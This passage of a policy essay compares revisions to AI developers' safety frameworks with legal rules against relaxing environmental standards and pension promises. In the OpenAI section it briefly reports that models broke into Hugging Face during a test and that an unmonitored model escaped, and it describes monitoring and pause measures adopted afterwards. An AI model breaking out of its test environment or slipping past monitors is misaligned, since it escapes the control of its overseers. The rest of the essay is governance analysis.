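| Outside access | A promise to keep enabling external research and government access | Independent testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted, and if it is available and feasible |

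Fortune (2025) drew attention to the change in the release rule. This was a smaller retreat than it sounds, because the old rule applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. A very capable model with good safeguards could have passed under either version. But the test for whether the safeguards are good enough changed from a rating on a published scale to a judgement that they reduce the risk sufficiently. OpenAI said it had removed the terms "low" and "medium" because they played no part in its work under the framework.

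OpenAI said it moved nuclear risks because the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is classified, so it cannot study the threat fully on its own, and because fissile material is hard to get. But it gave no reason for making its promise of outside access more discretionary, and Zhu found that none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned that change.

Persuasion was the most disputed removal from OpenAI's framework. OpenAI now reserves the framework for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It argued that persuasion did not fit its criteria and needed societal solutions. It said it would continue to ban the use of its products for political campaigning and to investigate influence operations.

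The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but not that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. He pointed to the beta's Critical threshold, which described a model persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could plausibly do severe harm even under OpenAI's new definition. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger, because OpenAI's reply mostly concerns today's weaker forms of persuasion, and a threshold is meant for capabilities that do not exist yet.

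OpenAI addressed manipulation again in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", a risk that the EU's code of practice requires signatories to assess. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law. The two documents differ in scope and, in places, in how they define catastrophic risk. Someone who followed only the Preparedness Framework would conclude that OpenAI no longer assesses manipulation.

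#### The competitor clause

Under version 2, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is about marginal risk, since withholding dangerous help prevents less harm if terrorists can already get it from another company's model. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a system without them, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

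These conditions make the clause narrower than a general right to match competitors, but they would not necessarily prevent a large drop in safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, two careful developers both scored eight, and a careless third released a model at three. If both careful developers had a clause like OpenAI's, each could drop to four and still be more protective than the careless one. The requirement not to increase overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has complied.

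Whenever OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether a release's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose and the safeguards on those models. This passage is less noticeable than the competitor clause but may matter more in practice, because it means competitors' conduct can influence ordinary release decisions too. Only the competitor clause requires OpenAI to announce an adjustment.

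Fortune reported criticism of the competitor clause, but AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version as a whole "clearly better but underspecified", though also totally inadequate. It praised the framework's clearer account of how evaluations and safeguards fit together, and its attention to misaligned models used inside the company, which the beta had hardly covered. The post's main complaint was that OpenAI said so little about how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked. Yet Zhu found that OpenAI had loosened nearly all the existing commitments it changed. The revision probably made the framework both more sensible and less binding.

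### The rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical capability. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would halt its development until the company had specified adequate safeguards.

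On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened security and expanded its tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test.

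Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" its framework. It wanted the new version to cover training as well as deployment and to reflect more capable models and the environments in which they run. It had already made several changes:

- It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run remained on hold.
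- It required stronger isolation for any work that executed code written by a model.
- Automated monitors now checked all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a certain level of capability used tools. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of the inference compute (the computing power used to run the models) that it covered. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is a good argument for letting developers revise their frameworks, since a framework that applies safeguards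 only after a model reaches a threshold offers little protection if the developer misjudges the model.

The new framework does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so version 2 still appears to be the current Preparedness Framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and cited the existing framework. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it published guidelines for the safety documentation it thinks should precede large training runs, and said it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards from training to deployment.

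OpenAI thus reached Critical capability before updating the framework, although it had expected to update it first. It also did not stop all work on Astra. It kept many workloads paused but let training and evaluations continue where they met the new security requirements. Whether this counts as the promised halt depends on whether requirements published in a blog post can serve as the missing Critical standard.

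The new measures are expensive and stricter than anything OpenAI had promised in this area. But as long as they appear only in blog posts, OpenAI could drop them without revising its framework, and someone comparing versions of the framework would not see the change.

### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind's most discussed change was to its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to Zhu, version 2.0 referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", while version 3.0, published in 2025, refers only to acceleration "from historical rates". Google DeepMind did not mention this change in its announcement.

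The removed number was only an example, so it never strictly bound the company. Removing the dates may matter more. Suppose progress in 2025 and 2026 was already one and a half times as fast as in 2020–2024. If "historical" now means those two years, progress would have to reach three times the 2020–2024 rate before it counted as a doubling. The threshold could keep rising as AI improved, without any further revision.

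Other developers have kept numbers in comparable thresholds. Numbers make it easier to hold a developer to a threshold than adverbs do, but only if everyone knows what the numbers measure. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes achieving a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Five weeks later, Anthropic had to clarify that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall, not researchers' productivity.

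xAI has published five versions of its framework, the latest in June 2026, and no account of any revision. One can imagine a respectable reason for dropping its 50% limit on the MASK honesty test in June. After its own coding model exceeded the limit, xAI may have concluded that a single score was a poor guide for all its products. But xAI did not say this when it made the revision, so there is no stated reason to assess.

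Meta's 2026 version is the hardest to classify, because Meta mostly added commitments but also loosened its promise not to release high-risk models. Meta published an itemised account of its changes, but by Zhu's coding it omitted 34 of the 81 material ones. Since Meta changed only 24 existing commitments, at least ten of the omitted changes must have been additions. Companies presumably want to advertise new commitments, so Meta's omissions look at least partly like poor record-keeping.

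### Moves in the other direction

Anthropic has also tightened its policy since the rewrite. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and it requires the company to brief the trust regularly. Anthropic created the trust, so this is not the same as outside control, but it gives someone other than management a say over when a review takes place and who conducts it.

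Anthropic made the clearest move towards caution nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

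Amodei is convinced that developers now need to slow down enough to proceed safely, but he calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators embedded in the companies, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. He presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following such rules voluntarily.

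The delay counts against the strongest version of the collective-action defence, since a leading developer decided it could slow down alone. But the sacrifice was small. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) modelled the training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A pause under the old policy could have lasted much longer, because it would have continued until the safeguards were ready.

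Amodei described the measures as voluntary and unilateral. Since version 3.1, the policy has made clear that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks it should, even when the policy doesn't require a pause. Anthropic may also resume whenever it likes. A rule against weakening frameworks would not have produced the delay, and it would not prevent Anthropic from ending the delay early unless the company first wrote the delay into a framework.

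### Stated reasons and real motives

Almost all the evidence about why developers revised their frameworks comes from the developers, who have an interest in how the revisions look. For example, Anthropic may have edited its footnote about insiders because it concluded that stopping a sophisticated insider was unrealistic at that stage and that it had promised too much in the old wording. Or it may have changed the standard because it found that it could not meet it in time for a launch. The edit would be identical in both cases, and both explanations could be true.

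The timing of a revision isn't enough to establish why a developer made it. A developer that loosens a commitment just before it takes effect may be avoiding the burden of complying, or it may have learned only then, from trying to comply, that the commitment was badly designed. Anthropic's laboratory trial and missed deadline are examples of what a company learns only by trying to follow its own policy.

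Internal documents would be more informative than the published versions. Earlier drafts might show which alternatives the company rejected, and board papers might show whether it knew it would miss the old standard. A court or regulator might be able to demand such records, but outsiders cannot.

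## Court records: environmental rules against relaxing standards

Outsiders can often make an environmental regulator justify a revised standard in court, but they have no such power over an AI developer that revises its safety commitments. Some environmental statutes forbid regulators to lower an existing standard, and people harmed by the change can ask a court to restore the old one. The clearest court records concern three US statutes, because each covers a standard expressed as a number: a limit in a discharge permit, a concentration of ozone in the air, or the minimum efficiency of an appliance.

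### Discharge permits

A factory or sewage works that discharges into American rivers needs a permit under the *Federal Water Pollution Control Act*, better known as the Clean Water Act. Permits last up to five years. A state agency usually renews them, and otherwise the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does. Section 402(o), which Congress added in 1987, generally forbids the renewing agency to make a limit less stringent than the comparable one in the old permit.

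The rule treats two kinds of limit differently. If no national guideline existed for an industry, the authority had to set the limit using its own judgement, and it may not loosen that limit merely because EPA later publishes a more lenient guideline. Limits based on the condition of the river are somewhat more flexible. According to EPA guidance, the authority may loosen these if it complies with section 303(d)(4). If the river does not yet meet the water quality standard, all the loosened limits together must generally still bring it up to standard. If the river already meets the standard, the authority must follow the state's policy against degrading clean water.

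For the invented dye works, the baseline would therefore be the 10 kilograms of copper in its permit, even if it really discharged only 6. Section 402(o) also has exceptions, which allow a looser limit in these cases:

- The owner has substantially altered or extended the works since the last permit, and this justifies a looser limit.
- New information has become available that would have justified a looser limit at the time. Revised regulations, guidance and test methods do not count.
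- The authority made a technical mistake or misread the law when it set a limit using its own judgement.
- Events outside the owner's control make a looser limit necessary, and there is no reasonable remedy.
- The owner has obtained one of several special modifications listed in the Act.
- The owner installed the required treatment equipment and ran it properly, but still could not meet the limit. The new limit may then reflect what the equipment actually achieved.

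Even when an exception applies, a renewed permit may not be looser than the national guidelines in force at renewal, and may not loosen a limit if doing so would make the river violate its water quality standard.

These exceptions put most of the burden on whoever wants the looser limit. An owner who finds a limit too hard to meet gets relief only after buying the equipment and trying to meet it. None applies merely because a competitor has a looser permit, so the exceptions have no equivalent of the competitor clauses in safety frameworks.

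Still, regulators do use the exceptions. In *Rio Hondo Land v. EPA* (2021), a ranch owner in New Mexico challenged the 2017 permit of a wastewater plant that discharges into the Rio Ruidoso. EPA had relied on a 2016 pollution budget for the river. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this reasonable, held that EPA had correctly applied one of the exceptions, and left the permit in place. The *Antibacksliding* article in the Environmental Law Reporter warns permit holders to be wary of the limits they accept, which suggests that the rule is strict enough to worry them.

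### Ozone: weaker controls under a stricter standard

EPA also sets national limits for air pollutants such as ozone, and states must bring their polluted areas within them. The worse an area's ozone, the more time it gets and the tougher the measures it must adopt. If EPA relaxes a national limit, section 172(e) of the Clean Air Act requires it to keep controls that are "not less stringent" than before in areas that have not yet met the old limit.

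In 1997 EPA concluded that prolonged exposure to ozone was more harmful than short peaks. It replaced a limit of 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour, with one of 0.08 averaged over eight hours. An eight-hour limit of 0.09 would have given about the same protection as the old limit, so the new one was slightly stricter. But air quality had improved since 1990, and when EPA reclassified areas in 2004, many fell into a milder category with fewer compulsory measures. EPA kept some of the measures tied to the old limit and let states drop others.

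The air regulator for the Los Angeles region, several states and a group of environmental organisations sued EPA, arguing that it had kept too little. Business groups also sued, arguing that it had kept too much. In *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, mostly sided with the states and environmental organisations.

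The wording of section 172(e) supported the business groups, since it mentions only relaxing a limit and EPA had tightened one. Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for example, had missed its 1999 deadline by 0.002 parts per million, so it had to adopt the measures for areas with "severe" ozone. EPA reclassified it under the new limit as "marginal", the mildest category, and its chamber of commerce argued that it no longer had to finish adopting the tougher measures. The court disagreed, saying Congress had put states on "a one-way street whose only outlet is attainment".

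EPA had reasoned that if Congress wanted to preserve controls when a limit became looser, it would also want to preserve them when a limit became stricter. In its 2007 opinion on rehearing, the D.C. Circuit agreed, because otherwise EPA could keep "strengthening" the limit by tiny amounts and never impose the controls that Congress had scheduled for later. The court deferred to EPA on this point. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024, so a court facing a similar new question would have to interpret the statute for itself.

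A safety framework can also improve overall while many of its existing commitments weaken, as OpenAI's did in 2025. A rule that required only a more ambitious overall aim would allow such a revision.

#### What counts as a control

The second dispute was about which measures EPA had to preserve. EPA argued that several of the measures it had let states drop were not "controls", or did not yet apply. The court rejected each argument.

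| Measure | Why EPA let states drop it | Why the court disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permits for new and expanded plants | They only limit growth, and nobody can calculate the reduction in advance | EPA never claimed that dropping them would leave ozone unaffected, and it had called them controls before |
| Fees for big polluters in areas that miss their final deadline | No fees were due until after EPA had dropped the old limit | The threat of fees was meant to influence states well before then |
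| Back-up measures for areas that fall behind | Nothing had triggered them yet | It did not matter whether anything had triggered them |
| Caps on traffic emissions in transport plans | Two sets of caps would be burdensome and confusing | The statute requires EPA to preserve such measures even when they belong to an outdated limit |

The court's test was whether a measure was "designed to constrain ozone". This is broad enough to cover permits, fees and plans, which are not themselves pollution limits. A similar test for AI would cover any commitment designed to limit catastrophic risk, probably including audits and reports as well as thresholds and safeguards.

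The argument about fees is the most relevant to safety frameworks. Under EPA's interpretation, the agency could have changed the limit shortly before each deadline, so that no polluter ever paid the fees. By the court's reasoning, a commitment such as Anthropic's implied pause can be part of the baseline before anything triggers it, because it is supposed to affect what people do in the meantime.

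The court did let EPA retire the old ozone limit, over the environmental groups' objections. A regulator could therefore update its science as long as it kept the controls. The court cancelled the unlawful parts of EPA's rule and sent them back to the agency. On rehearing, it clarified that the valid parts remained in force and that the old traffic caps were needed only until new ones were ready.

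#### The second round

EPA lowered the limit again in 2008, to 0.075 parts per million, and in 2015 it revoked the 1997 limit. Environmental groups sued again, and in *South Coast Air Quality Management District v. EPA* (2018), the D.C. Circuit struck down nine parts of EPA's new rule.

Several of these concerned "orphan" areas, which EPA had classed as meeting the 2008 limit but never formally removed from the list of areas violating the 1997 limit. The court held that an area had to meet five statutory conditions before it could drop its controls, despite EPA's seemingly reasonable argument that air clean enough for the stricter 2008 limit must also be clean enough for the older one. For example, an area had to show that its air had improved because of permanent and enforceable reductions in emissions, and have an approved plan for keeping the air clean for at least ten years. The court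 also struck down a shortcut EPA had offered that skipped some of the conditions. Areas that met all five conditions for the 2008 limit could drop the older controls.

The environmental groups lost on at least six other points. For instance, the court let EPA measure progress from 2011 because the statute specified a starting year only for the original limit. The South Coast regulator also lost its own challenge, which sought to count emission cuts outside the polluted area towards its targets. In a September 2018 order, the D.C. Circuit adjusted one part of its decision, about transport planning in orphan areas, at EPA's request.

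Section 172(e) also allows substitutes. The South Coast regulator replaced the fees for big polluters with its own programme, which EPA approved as no less stringent. Environmental groups challenged the approval, but the Ninth Circuit upheld it in *Natural Res. Defense Counsel v. U.S. Envtl. Prot. Agency* (2015). A regulator can thus replace a measure if it shows that the new one is at least as demanding, which is easier when the results of both can be measured, for example in money or tonnes of pollution.

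### Air conditioners

Congress first tried a largely voluntary approach to appliance efficiency, based on labels and targets, in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. Three years later it lost patience and told the new Department of Energy to set compulsory standards. The department missed several deadlines and then decided that none of the nine most important products needed a standard. In 1987 Congress enacted a compromise between manufacturers and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. The compromise wrote the first standards into the statute and added section 325(o)(1), under which the department "may not prescribe any amended standard" that lets a product use more energy or be less efficient.

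The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, applied this rule in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004). On 22 January 2001, just after a change of president, the department published a standard requiring central air conditioners to score at least 13 on an efficiency scale called SEER. The statute had set the minimum at 10 for most models, and manufacturers had until 2006 to meet the new standard. The new administration delayed the standard's effective date twice, the second time indefinitely. In May 2002 it replaced the standard with one of 12.

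NRDC, consumer groups and ten states sued. The parties disagreed about when 13 had become the baseline. The department argued that it could change a standard until the rule's effective date, or until it had finished reconsidering the standard, whichever was later. But the department controlled both dates, so it could have kept section 325(o)(1) from ever applying by postponing the effective date or continuing to reconsider. The court held that a standard became the baseline when the department published it, even though manufacturers had years to comply.

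The department also claimed an inherent power to reconsider its rules. The court answered that an agency has only the powers Congress gives it, and that this statute provided another remedy. Anyone harmed by a new standard had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

The department gave up and restored the standard of 13 in *Energy Conservation Program for Consumer Products* (2004). An association of manufacturers had been challenging that standard in another court but withdrew its case because it wanted certainty about the rules.

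The decision left small-duct, high-velocity systems, a type of air conditioner made by only two companies, subject to the standard of 13, although the department had concluded that they were unlikely to reach even 12. The January 2001 rule had not put them in a separate category, and section 325(o)(1), unlike the Clean Water Act, has no exception for mistakes. The department could only tell the two companies how to apply for hardship relief. Air conditioners for cramped spaces avoided this problem because the department had postponed their standard in January 2001, so they had no existing standard to relax.

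A strict rule against relaxing standards can therefore preserve errors. It may still be fair if companies can challenge a standard at the start and apply for individual relief later, as they could here. But both options depend on someone other than the company deciding whether the standard is too strict.

### Appliance rollbacks since 2025

The second Trump administration has tried several ways of weakening the appliance programme. In *A Year After DOE's Efficiency Rollback, Four Rules Are Gone for Good*, Solano reports that the Department of Energy postponed seven rules in February 2025. Congress then cancelled four of them under the Congressional Review Act, which allows it to overturn recent regulations by a simple majority, and the president signed the resolutions on 9 May. The other three were still unresolved when Solano wrote, about a year after the postponements.

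Section 325(o)(1) could not prevent Congress from cancelling the rules, since it binds only the department. The Congressional Review Act even makes the cancelled rules harder to restore, because an agency may not reissue one in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law. The department still had to carry out the cancellations. For example, its *Energy Conservation Program for Appliance Standards* (2025) removed certification, labelling and enforcement provisions for several types of equipment.

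In May 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) also proposed to abolish the efficiency standards for compact residential clothes washers. It is unclear whether it has finalised the proposal. The Second Circuit did not have to decide whether the department may abolish a standard. Section 325(o)(1) forbids a weaker "amended standard", and the department could argue that abolishing a standard does not amend it. It would be odd, though, if the department could abolish a standard that it was not allowed to weaken even slightly.

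An agency can also avoid a rule against weakening standards by stopping a standard before it becomes the baseline. The department withdrew a rule for electric motors that it had completed under the previous administration. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported that businesses had expected to save up to $56 billion on their utility bills over 30 years of sales. Andrew deLaski, who campaigns for efficiency standards, asked, "When is a rule final?" The Second Circuit held that a rule is final when it is published, which leaves completed standards unprotected until then. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order to publish four standards that the department had finished in 2016 but not published. But the court relied on the department's own regulations, which the department might be able to change.

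Standards can also fail in court for reasons unrelated to backsliding. In August 2026 a Fifth Circuit panel ordered the department to reconsider its 2024 standards for ovens, stoves and cooktops (Farah, *Court nixes Biden-era efficiency rule for cooking appliances*, 2026). The court noted in its opinion that a new standard's benefits must exceed its burdens. An anti-regression rule does not protect a standard that the regulator adopted unlawfully.

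The department's latest proposal, announced in *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026), would change the procedure for setting future standards. Despite the announcement's title, the proposal repeals no existing standard, as Resnick points out in *DOE Proposes Rule to 'Permanently End' Future Appliance Efficiency Mandates*. But it would make tightening standards later substantially harder. A rule against backsliding can do little about this, since it does not require the department to tighten standards.

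Walton (2026), in *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*, reports that manufacturers liked the prospect of a more predictable process but objected to applying the changes to standards the US Department of Energy had already finalised. Companies that have already redesigned their products presumably do not want to compete with cheaper, less efficient ones. AI developers that have already paid for strong safeguards might have a similar reason to support a rule against relaxing them, provided that it bound their competitors too.

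### France: ministers and parliament

France made non-regression a general principle of its environmental code through a biodiversity law of August 2016. Under this principle, laws and regulations may only improve environmental protection, taking account of current scientific and technical knowledge. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French statutes, upheld the principle but interpreted it as binding the ministers who write regulations, so Parliament could still weaken its own laws.

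In December 2017, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, used the principle to cancel parts of a government decree that had reduced the number of building projects needing an environmental assessment. Allier Nature, a local environmental federation, had challenged the decree. The decree moved some projects from compulsory assessment to a case-by-case decision. The court did not regard this as a regression, because the authorities still had to assess any project likely to have significant effects. The decree exempted other projects entirely, which the court held was lawful only if projects of that type were unlikely to have significant effects. It cancelled the exemptions that failed this test, including one for small motor-sport tracks.

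The court had no number to compare, so it asked whether a harmful project could now escape scrutiny. A similar question could help evaluate safety frameworks that replace a fixed rule with a judgement. In France, however, a public authority decided which projects needed assessing, so the question would be less useful if the developer made the judgement itself.

The constitution places a weaker limit on Parliament. The Charter for the Environment, which has constitutional force, guarantees everyone the right to live in a balanced environment that respects health. Two rulings on neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees, show how far Parliament can relax standards within this limit. France had banned these insecticides in the same 2016 law that introduced the non-regression principle. Parliament later voted for exemptions twice, and both times members who opposed them referred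 the law to the Conseil constitutionnel.

| | Exemption of 2020 | Exemption of 2025, for acetamiprid and similar substances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crops | Sugar beet | Any crop under serious threat with no adequate alternative |
| Duration | Until 1 July 2023 | No fixed end |
| Method | Treated seeds | Any, including spraying |
| Ruling | Upheld | Struck down |

In 2020 the Conseil accepted that parliament could restrict the right for a reason of general interest, such as protecting sugar production from a virus, if the restriction was proportionate. In 2025 it again accepted that parliament had a legitimate reason, but found the exemption too broad. The two decisions suggest that a court can enforce a flexible principle if it examines the limits of each exception. The drawback is that nobody could have been sure of the outcome in advance, as they could with a numerical comparison such as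 12 against 13.

### Belgium's standstill duty

Article 23 of the Belgian constitution includes a right to a healthy environment. Belgian courts derive a standstill duty from it, under which legislators may not significantly reduce the existing level of protection unless the general interest justifies it. The duty binds parliaments more directly than the French code does, but judges still decide which reductions are significant and whether they are justified.

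In September 2025 Belgium's Constitutional Court applied the duty to a delayed car ban. The Brussels region had scheduled a ban on certain older petrol and diesel cars for January 2025, but its parliament postponed it to 2027. The clean-air group Les chercheurs d'air and others challenged the postponement. The court suspended the postponement, finding that they had made a serious case that it was a significant step backwards without adequate justification. As in the American cases about fees and air conditioners, the protection had not yet taken effect when the authorities tried to remove it.

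### Escazú and international law

Only a few other countries have anything comparable. Mitchell and Munro cite a study of environmental matters in 193 national constitutions that identified a non-regression principle in France, Belgium, Hungary and several Latin American countries. They also cite research that found no such general principle in US environmental law. Some individual US statutes restrict the weakening of standards. Where a statute doesn't, an agency can usually weaken a standard if it follows the right procedure and gives adequate reasons.

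The 2018 Escazú Agreement was the first international environmental treaty to mention non-regression explicitly. It covers access to environmental information, participation in decisions, and access to justice in Latin America and the Caribbean. Its parties "shall be guided by" several principles, including non-regression. According to Mitchell and Munro, this is a statement of principle, not an operative obligation subject to dispute settlement. A judge might use it to interpret other parts of the treaty, but a government that considered the principle and then weakened its law could argue that it had been guided by it.

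Some scholars think that international law already contains a general principle of non-regression. Their main evidence is Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement, under which each country's successive climate pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last. Mitchell and Munro are not persuaded. They examined the negotiating history and found that countries adopted the clause because their combined pledges were too small to avoid dangerous warming. Nothing in the record suggests that the countries were applying an existing principle. Environmental non-regression clauses are common in trade and investment agreements, but they bind only the parties to each agreement.

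Attempts to establish a general principle against relaxing environmental standards have also met resistance. In negotiations for a 2012 UN conference, a group of developing countries proposed including one in the final declaration. The US, Japan and Canada reportedly opposed it, and the final text left it out. The principle came up again in UN talks about a treaty on environmental principles, where China and Colombia wanted its meaning clarified. Those talks seem to have ended without an agreement.

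Human rights law gives the principle a firmer basis. The UN Human Rights Council recognised a right to a clean and healthy environment in 2021, and a UN expert has found a strong presumption against backward steps in protections that fall under human rights. A state that deliberately took such a step would have to prove that it had first considered all the alternatives and that the step was justified. This reasoning does not cover every environmental protection, because some have little to do with human rights.

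Mitchell and Munro concluded in 2023 that the principle was still emerging, and later developments do not clearly overturn this conclusion. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement must become more demanding over time, but it was interpreting that agreement. Even if a general international rule against regression existed, an AI developer could not break it, because the proposed principle is addressed to states.

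### When the rules held

In every case the challengers won, someone other than the losing party had written the rule against relaxing standards. Congress had restricted EPA and the Department of Energy, the French parliament had restricted ministers, and the French and Belgian constitutions had restricted legislators. When the body that wanted to lower a standard could also change the rule, as Congress could with appliances, the rule did not stop it. An AI developer is in the same position as Congress because it writes its own framework. Copying section 325(o)(1) into that framework would achieve little if the developer could delete it.

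Numerical standards help courts less than one might expect. They made the air conditioner case easy in one respect, but the parties still fought for years over which number was the baseline. The ozone cases were mostly about permits, fees and plans, which judges could assess because the statute described each one in detail and everyone agreed on how to measure ozone. A court comparing two AI safety frameworks would have neither a detailed statute nor an agreed way to measure safety.

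More importantly, the party bound by the rule could not decide when it applied. The Energy Department lost because it claimed control over the dates that would have triggered the rule against relaxing standards, and EPA lost when it let areas skip the formal steps for dropping controls. OpenAI's competitor clause also has conditions, but OpenAI decides whether they are met. The Clean Water Act gives permitting authorities similar freedom to apply its exceptions, but their decisions can be challenged in court. A downstream ranch brought such a challenge and lost, but EPA had to defend its reasons to the judges.

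These cases are prominent ones, not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often the rules succeed. Even a count of every judgment would be misleading. American authorities renew thousands of discharge permits a year, and a looser limit may never reach a court if nobody notices it or if those who do cannot afford a lawyer. On the other hand, the rules may have deterred many relaxations, which would not appear in court judgments either.

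The challengers in these cases could usually see what was changing, because the authorities had to publish it. EPA explained in the Federal Register which ozone measures states could drop and why, and the D.C. Circuit quoted those explanations when it ruled against the agency. If an AI developer revised its safety framework without announcing it, opponents would have to discover the revision before they could challenge it.

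## Court and arbitration records: employers who cut back their own promises

Environmental rules against relaxing standards mostly bind public authorities. Labour law is a closer match for safety frameworks because many of its disputes concern promises that a private company wrote itself and later wanted to reduce. The rules in these disputes bind the employer or its pension plan, whereas the labour clauses in trade agreements bind states. US employers don't have to offer a pension, a job-security policy or health insurance in retirement, but courts have held some of them to such promises and let others withdraw. Much depends on who holds the promise, meaning who is owed it and can enforce it.

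### Pensions that employees have already earned

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) regulates private pension plans in the United States. Its "anti-cutback" rule, section 204(g), prohibits plan amendments that reduce a participant's accrued benefit, the part of the pension already earned (U.S. Code, *Benefit accrual requirements*).

Suppose a plan promises $50 a month in retirement for each year of work. An employee with ten years' service has accrued $500 a month. The employer may lower the rate to $30 for future years, so after another ten years the employee would get $500 + $300 = $800 a month. But the employer may not apply the new rate to the first ten years, which would reduce the total to $600. The baseline therefore rises with each year of work, and the employer can slow or stop the rise but not reverse it.

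The rule also protects early retirement benefits and the employee's choice of how to receive the money. It has narrow exceptions, including one for plans facing "substantial business hardship" and another for certain plans that have been shut down. The Treasury must also exempt the removal of benefits that make a plan too complicated, as long as no participant loses more than a trivial amount. An employer cannot cut accrued pensions merely because its competitors offer smaller ones.

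#### The construction supervisor

Thomas Heinz worked in construction in central Illinois and retired early in 1996. His pension plan paid him the same monthly amount he would have received at the normal retirement age, but it would suspend the payments if he returned to work as a construction worker. Heinz took a job as a construction supervisor, which the plan allowed. In 1998 the plan extended this restriction to any job in the construction industry. It warned Heinz that it would suspend his pension if he kept his job, and it stopped paying when he did.

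Heinz and another retiree sued. The trial court sided with the plan and the appeals court with the retirees. In *Central Laborers' Pension Fund v. Heinz* (2004), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the retirees and rejected the plan's three main arguments:

- The plan argued that the size of the pension had not changed. A pension of $100 a month was still $100 in any month when the plan paid it. The court replied that on this reading even a permanent suspension would not reduce the pension.
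- The plan argued that suspending a benefit is different from eliminating or reducing it. The court accepted that a plan may enforce conditions it set before the employee earned the benefit. But a condition added afterwards makes the benefit less valuable immediately, whether or not the plan ever uses it to stop a payment.
- The plan pointed to another section of ERISA, which lets plans suspend the pensions of retirees who return to the same trade. The court held that this section describes what a plan may offer in advance and does not authorise retroactive changes.

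The second point applies to competitor clauses. Adding one to a framework doesn't immediately change the developer's safeguards, but by the court's reasoning it already makes the promise worth less. A regulator could therefore treat the new clause as a weakening without waiting for the developer to use it.

Four of the nine justices joined the ruling on the assumption that the government could still issue regulations allowing plans to widen the list of forbidden jobs retroactively. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which helps to enforce the rule, forbade such amendments in its formal regulation but allowed them in its internal manual, and the government told the court that the IRS had routinely approved them. This practice had apparently gone on for years, and it ended because two retirees with their own money at stake could go to court.

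A plan also cannot avoid the anti-cutback rule by making the cut in a different document. In the *Battoni* case, a union health plan had been amended to deny health benefits to members who took a pension benefit they had already earned. Judge Smith of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2010 that this amendment broke the rule even though the pension plan itself had not changed. A rule for AI developers would similarly need to cover cuts made in other documents, because developers spread their commitments over frameworks, companion documents and blog posts.

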